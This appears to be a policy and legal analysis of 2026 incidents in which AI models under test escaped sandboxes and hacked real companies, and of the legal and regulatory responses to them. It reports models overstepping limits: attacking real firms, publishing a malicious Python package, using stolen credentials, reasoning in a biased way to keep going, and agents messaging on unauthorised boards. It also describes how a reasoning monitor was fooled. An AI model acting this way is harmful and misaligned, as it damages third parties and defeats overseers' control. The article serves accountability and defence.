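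All three incidents came from tests built by an outside partner, Irregular. The prompts described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. In one incident, the fictional target shared its name with a real company, and the model attacked the real company. In another, a model published a harmful package in a public library of Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used stolen credentials to go further into that company's systems. In the third, a model that couldn't reach its intended target searched for others online and got into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

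Anthropic's first search missed some transcripts. In August, while gathering material for METR, the company found a fourth incident that had happened in January, so the victims had gone at least six months without a warning. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, using an automatic first pass to pick out 9.2 million for a Claude model to review. The search found no other case as serious.

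Unlike in most hacking cases, only the developer knew about these victims. A government office that received such notices could look for other systems exposed in the same way, and could reach a company that had not answered an email from a stranger. FBI field offices routinely make such calls. Anthropic lists its testing partner, the affected organisations and the Python library's staff among those it told in July, but no government agency.

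One case began with a public body, the UK AI Security Institute. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model then took a series of unauthorised actions online. The institute reported this on August 4.

Much less is public about Meta and Google. Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" for letting a model reach the internet and hack another company, according to *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's models had broken into three companies (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*).

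### A bad test or a bad model?

In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to a failure of test equipment than of the model. The models had acted on false information they were given. In September it withdrew that judgement. Anthropic now thinks that its models reasoned in a biased way, picking the reading of the evidence that let them continue, and that they were reckless about the harm they might do.

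It reached this view partly by experiment. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 at various points in the incident and edited what the model could see. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge that it might cause harm, but did not change its behaviour much. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. In a replica of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. These figures may not carry over to real systems, because the replica was a simulation and the newer models acted only after saying that it was.

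The September account makes the incidents look more like a flaw in the model, and that matters for reporting. A developer can fix an open connection by closing it, but a model inclined to carry on regardless keeps that inclination wherever it is used. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour, though a jailbreak could bypass them.

The disclosure system has no good category for a model that does damage without an attacker. CERT/CC defines a vulnerability as something that lets someone violate a security policy, but no attacker was involved here. A researcher who found that a company's coding agent attacked a stranger's server one time in three could try VINCE or the developer's own form, but neither has a heading for this kind of report. A coordinator could at least use the replica's result, because it includes a rate and a task.

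### Does the hacking law cover an intrusion nobody ordered?

The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) points out that it would be a crime for a person to knowingly do what these models did. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act depends on authorisation and intent. Lack of authorisation is easy to show, since Hugging Face had authorised nobody, but intent is much harder because the Act requires a person who had it.

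The Justice Department's policy makes this harder still, because its prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). OpenAI says nobody there knew about the break-in until a week after it ended.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the published reports would read like an indictment with a confession inside it if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not look to the act in its current form. Ohm is right that the act forbids this conduct, but Bailey is right that it is hard to find a defendant with the necessary state of mind.

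Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, a client alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, suggest a way round the problem. One part of the act covers a person who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and as a result "recklessly causes damage". They argue that a company could count as reckless if it told a very capable model to exploit software flaws, turned off the model's safeguards, and left it connected to the outside world.

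The word "recklessly" applies only to the damage. The access must still be intentional, and a reckless test that leaks doesn't obviously meet that requirement. The two cited precedents have the same weakness. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program had spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. But his program was meant to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI had built a sandbox to prevent that. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a civil case, a court let a claim go forward over a remote update that had accidentally damaged a car's system, but Porsche had meant to reach the car.

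Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, argues that the first company could say it didn't know what its models could do, but that nobody can say so after a second, third and fourth case. This is a good argument that developers now know the risk. Knowing that a test might reach real systems doesn't amount to intending a particular break-in, but it would help a victim a great deal in a negligence suit, which only requires showing that the company was careless. Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti made a similar point to the Associated Press, comparing a developer to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked.

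New facts about what OpenAI knew could change the answer. In a letter on September 9, Senator Josh Hawley wrote that OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving and let the tests continue, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*. The METR assessment he relied on did not establish when OpenAI found out, though it noted that agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May. An employee who saw the agents inside someone else's servers and left them running would be in much more serious trouble than one who only saw them exchanging messages during a test.

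No court has yet decided how to judge intent when a program acts alone. On August 5 an appeals court ruled that Amazon was unlikely to win its claim that agents made by the AI company Perplexity had broken the act by secretly entering Amazon customers' accounts. But those agents were working for human users, as Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* notes.

Victims can also sue under the act, but they must first show a violation. A California law, Assembly Bill 316, limits the defences AI companies can raise (Scarcella and Merken, 2026, *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that AI labs were asking for an exemption from liability and that he opposed it. Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether its safety controls broke state consumer protection law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging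 Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*).

### What the FBI and the Justice Department have been told to do

Executive Order 14409, signed five weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, had already directed the Attorney General to prioritise AI-aided hacking cases. It specifically mentions people who use AI agents to take data that someone then uses to commit a crime. The order does not help with cases where nobody directed the agent at a target, because it creates no new crime and cannot remove the requirement to prove intent.

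Mondaq's *AI Authentication Management* suggests that prosecutors also consider the federal identity fraud law, because it covers the misuse of credentials and has broad, technology-neutral definitions. OpenAI's models did use stolen credentials, but that law also requires a person to act knowingly, so it has the same problem.

FBI Director Kash Patel set out the bureau's position at a hearing in mid-September, in answer to questions from Hawley. He called the autonomous attacks "the new frontier" and said the FBI had to go after people who create models that go rogue "for the specific purpose and with the intention to commit a criminal act", but could not punish people for lawfully making something that a criminal later altered.

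By that standard, the leading developers have little to fear from the FBI. The standard is sensible for criminals who build hacking models or strip the safeguards from someone else's. The summer's intrusions fit neither case, because the developers were lawfully running their own models and no criminal was involved. In his answer, Patel did not say what the bureau would do about a company that had ample warning and ran the test anyway.

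Hugging Face's complaint may not lead to a prosecution either. Its chief executive saw no malice on OpenAI's part, and in July The Record could not determine whether Hugging Face would withdraw the complaint. Prosecutors can proceed without a victim's consent, but they seldom want to when the suspect is cooperating, and OpenAI has published a 37-page account of what went wrong and is helping with the repairs.

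The FBI has spoken more readily about frontier models when the concern is a foreign government. In the September 8 warning about Chinese companies training their models on American ones, the FBI, CISA and the NSA judged that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. They said the companies had extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) since at least late 2024. According to MeriTalk, they advised developers to watch for unusual accounts and prompts, and to subtly change the answers they give suspected copiers to make them less useful. The agencies issued no comparable advice on what to do when a model broke into a company until October.

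Mills reports that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the act to "AI agent operators". Sokhansanj (2026) argues in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in and that Congress may need to legislate. Bailey doubts that rewriting the act would help, because such laws are meant to apply regardless of the technology used.

Making every intrusion by a test model a crime by the company that ran it would also give lawyers a strong reason to advise against searching for intrusions. Anthropic found its victims by searching its own records, and two of the organisations would not otherwise have known. A bill could avoid this problem by treating companies that search, report quickly and warn victims more leniently than those that do not. The act has no such provision, and no federal rule in force sets a deadline for developers to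 report these intrusions. State laws come closer, but California decided that the Hugging Face intrusion fell below its threshold.

### The accord and the task force

None of the federal measures that followed the summer's disclosures requires developers to report model flaws or creates an office where outsiders can report them. The measures are either promises by the companies or demands for information. The Federal Trade Commission can enforce its demands, but the others seeking information may not be able to.

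On September 29 President Trump met AI executives at the White House, and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord that promised internal controls and outside audits. An executive order of the same day told agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", according to the law firm Arnold & Porter in *What's In A Name?* (2026), which is why the name appears in later documents.

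Five days later the president announced the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that took over much of JCDC's work with industry. CISA had no visible part in it. Geller reported that it will also deal with civil society groups. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, took on the extra job of White House "AI czar".

The force could become the place where developers report security problems. OpenAI and its partners contacted it about the PHP flaws, but those were in ordinary software, and the companies already knew how to reach the force. A researcher who finds a jailbreak, or a small company that finds an unfamiliar agent in its network, has no published way to do so. Leaving CISA out makes this worse, because CISA has a public reporting page and staff who are used to dealing with people they don't know.

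### The Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas

In mid-October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) describes an investigation that began in the summer and reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic has said the inquiry could be costly and force it to change how it designs its models.

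The FTC is using its long-standing power over "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Experts whom Johnson interviewed suggested that regulators could treat unauthorised hacking by a company's agents as an unfair practice. The lack of intent that defeats a hacking charge would not defeat an unfairness case, because a practice can be unfair without anyone intending harm. A deception case would need different facts, such as a company telling customers its tests were secure when it knew they weren't.

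These subpoenas are the strongest federal tool used on the developers since the summer, because neither CISA nor CAISI can demand a developer's test records. But they cover past events and do not oblige OpenAI to notify the FTC the next time a model escapes. The commission takes complaints from the public, but its staff look for patterns of consumer harm and could not test a jailbreak or pass it to other developers in time to be useful.

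### The senators' letter

In a letter that became public in mid-October, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, asked the administration to do more. They wrote to Clayton and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. According to *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026), they cited claims that hundreds of such incidents, and possibly "tens of thousands", may have gone undetected at OpenAI for months. The upper figure should be treated with care because it covers a range of behaviour, and OpenAI says the Hugging Face attack is the most severe it has found.

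The senators want CAISSI to lead work on measurable safety and security standards, including for the places where companies train and test models. They want CAISSI, the national laboratories and the Energy Department to test whether models can hack, help with biological and chemical weapons, or escape a sandbox. Universities and qualified private companies could also test them.

Their case rests partly on how little independent testing there is now. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress that METR had studied the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's invitation. Its researchers can publish some findings, such as those about catastrophic risks, but non-disclosure agreements keep them from discussing others. An outside body that finds a serious flaw during such a review may therefore need the developer's agreement before telling anyone else about it.

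The letter has no legal force. If the administration adopted its proposals, CAISSI would have more staff and a firmer mandate, and would be a much better place to report a jailbreak. A standard on test environments would still not specify whom a company should contact when a model got out of one.

### What the October guidance asks for

On October 16 CISA, the NSA and CAISSI published joint guidance on securing test environments. It is the most detailed federal advice on the subject so far, and entirely voluntary, according to Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*. The agencies ask developers to:

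- build technical controls into the sandbox, and assess the model, the software around it, the host machine and the network as separate layers that can each stop an escape;
- use monitoring tools from outside the test to check that models do not gain access they should not have;
- search test environments for hidden footholds and unauthorised messages between agents;
- avoid relying only on AI systems to watch other AI systems, and test the controls with people as well as models;
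- write policies on when to shut down a test or a model, and involve senior executives in decisions to pause or restart;
- work more openly with independent auditors.

The list closely matches the summer's failures. An independent check of the network would probably have caught Anthropic's open connection, and the search for messages between agents responds to OpenAI's message board. Good evidence also supports the advice on AI monitors. Anthropic found that a new monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as a simulation. Painter told Congress that developers now leave most monitoring to other AI systems, because agents are too fast and too numerous for people to follow.

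A developer that ignores the guidance breaks no rule, but the guidance could matter in court because a victim suing for negligence can now cite it as a federal description of reasonable care. In August, Cohen and colleagues had already advised companies to record every decision to reduce safeguards and who approved it, because a careful record is a defence against a charge of recklessness.

The agencies wrote that the incidents raise new questions for "incident prevention, response, and reporting", but most of their advice concerns prevention. Companies can already report a break-in to CISA through its ordinary channels, and the guidance adds no requirement to do so. The guidance covers models that escape from a test, so it would not help a company that learned of a jailbreak in a model already on sale.

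### The December deadlines

On December 3 the White House set deadlines for the promises in the September accord. The six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

The auditors will start work a month before anyone has settled the standards for the controls they will audit. That may not matter much in the first few weeks, when auditors are mostly learning how a company works, but it would be a problem if they ended up measuring each company against its own rules, as happened with the developers' safety frameworks.

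The accord also does not bind any of the Chinese developers whose open-weight models American companies use, or any of the small firms, such as Irregular, that build test environments for large AI companies. All four of Anthropic's incidents began in an environment built by one such firm.

An auditor could be the first outsider to learn of a serious flaw in a model. The dates don't establish whether the auditor would then tell only the company's board, or also CAISSI or the other five companies, whose models may share the weakness. The January standards could settle this by specifying who must be told and how quickly.
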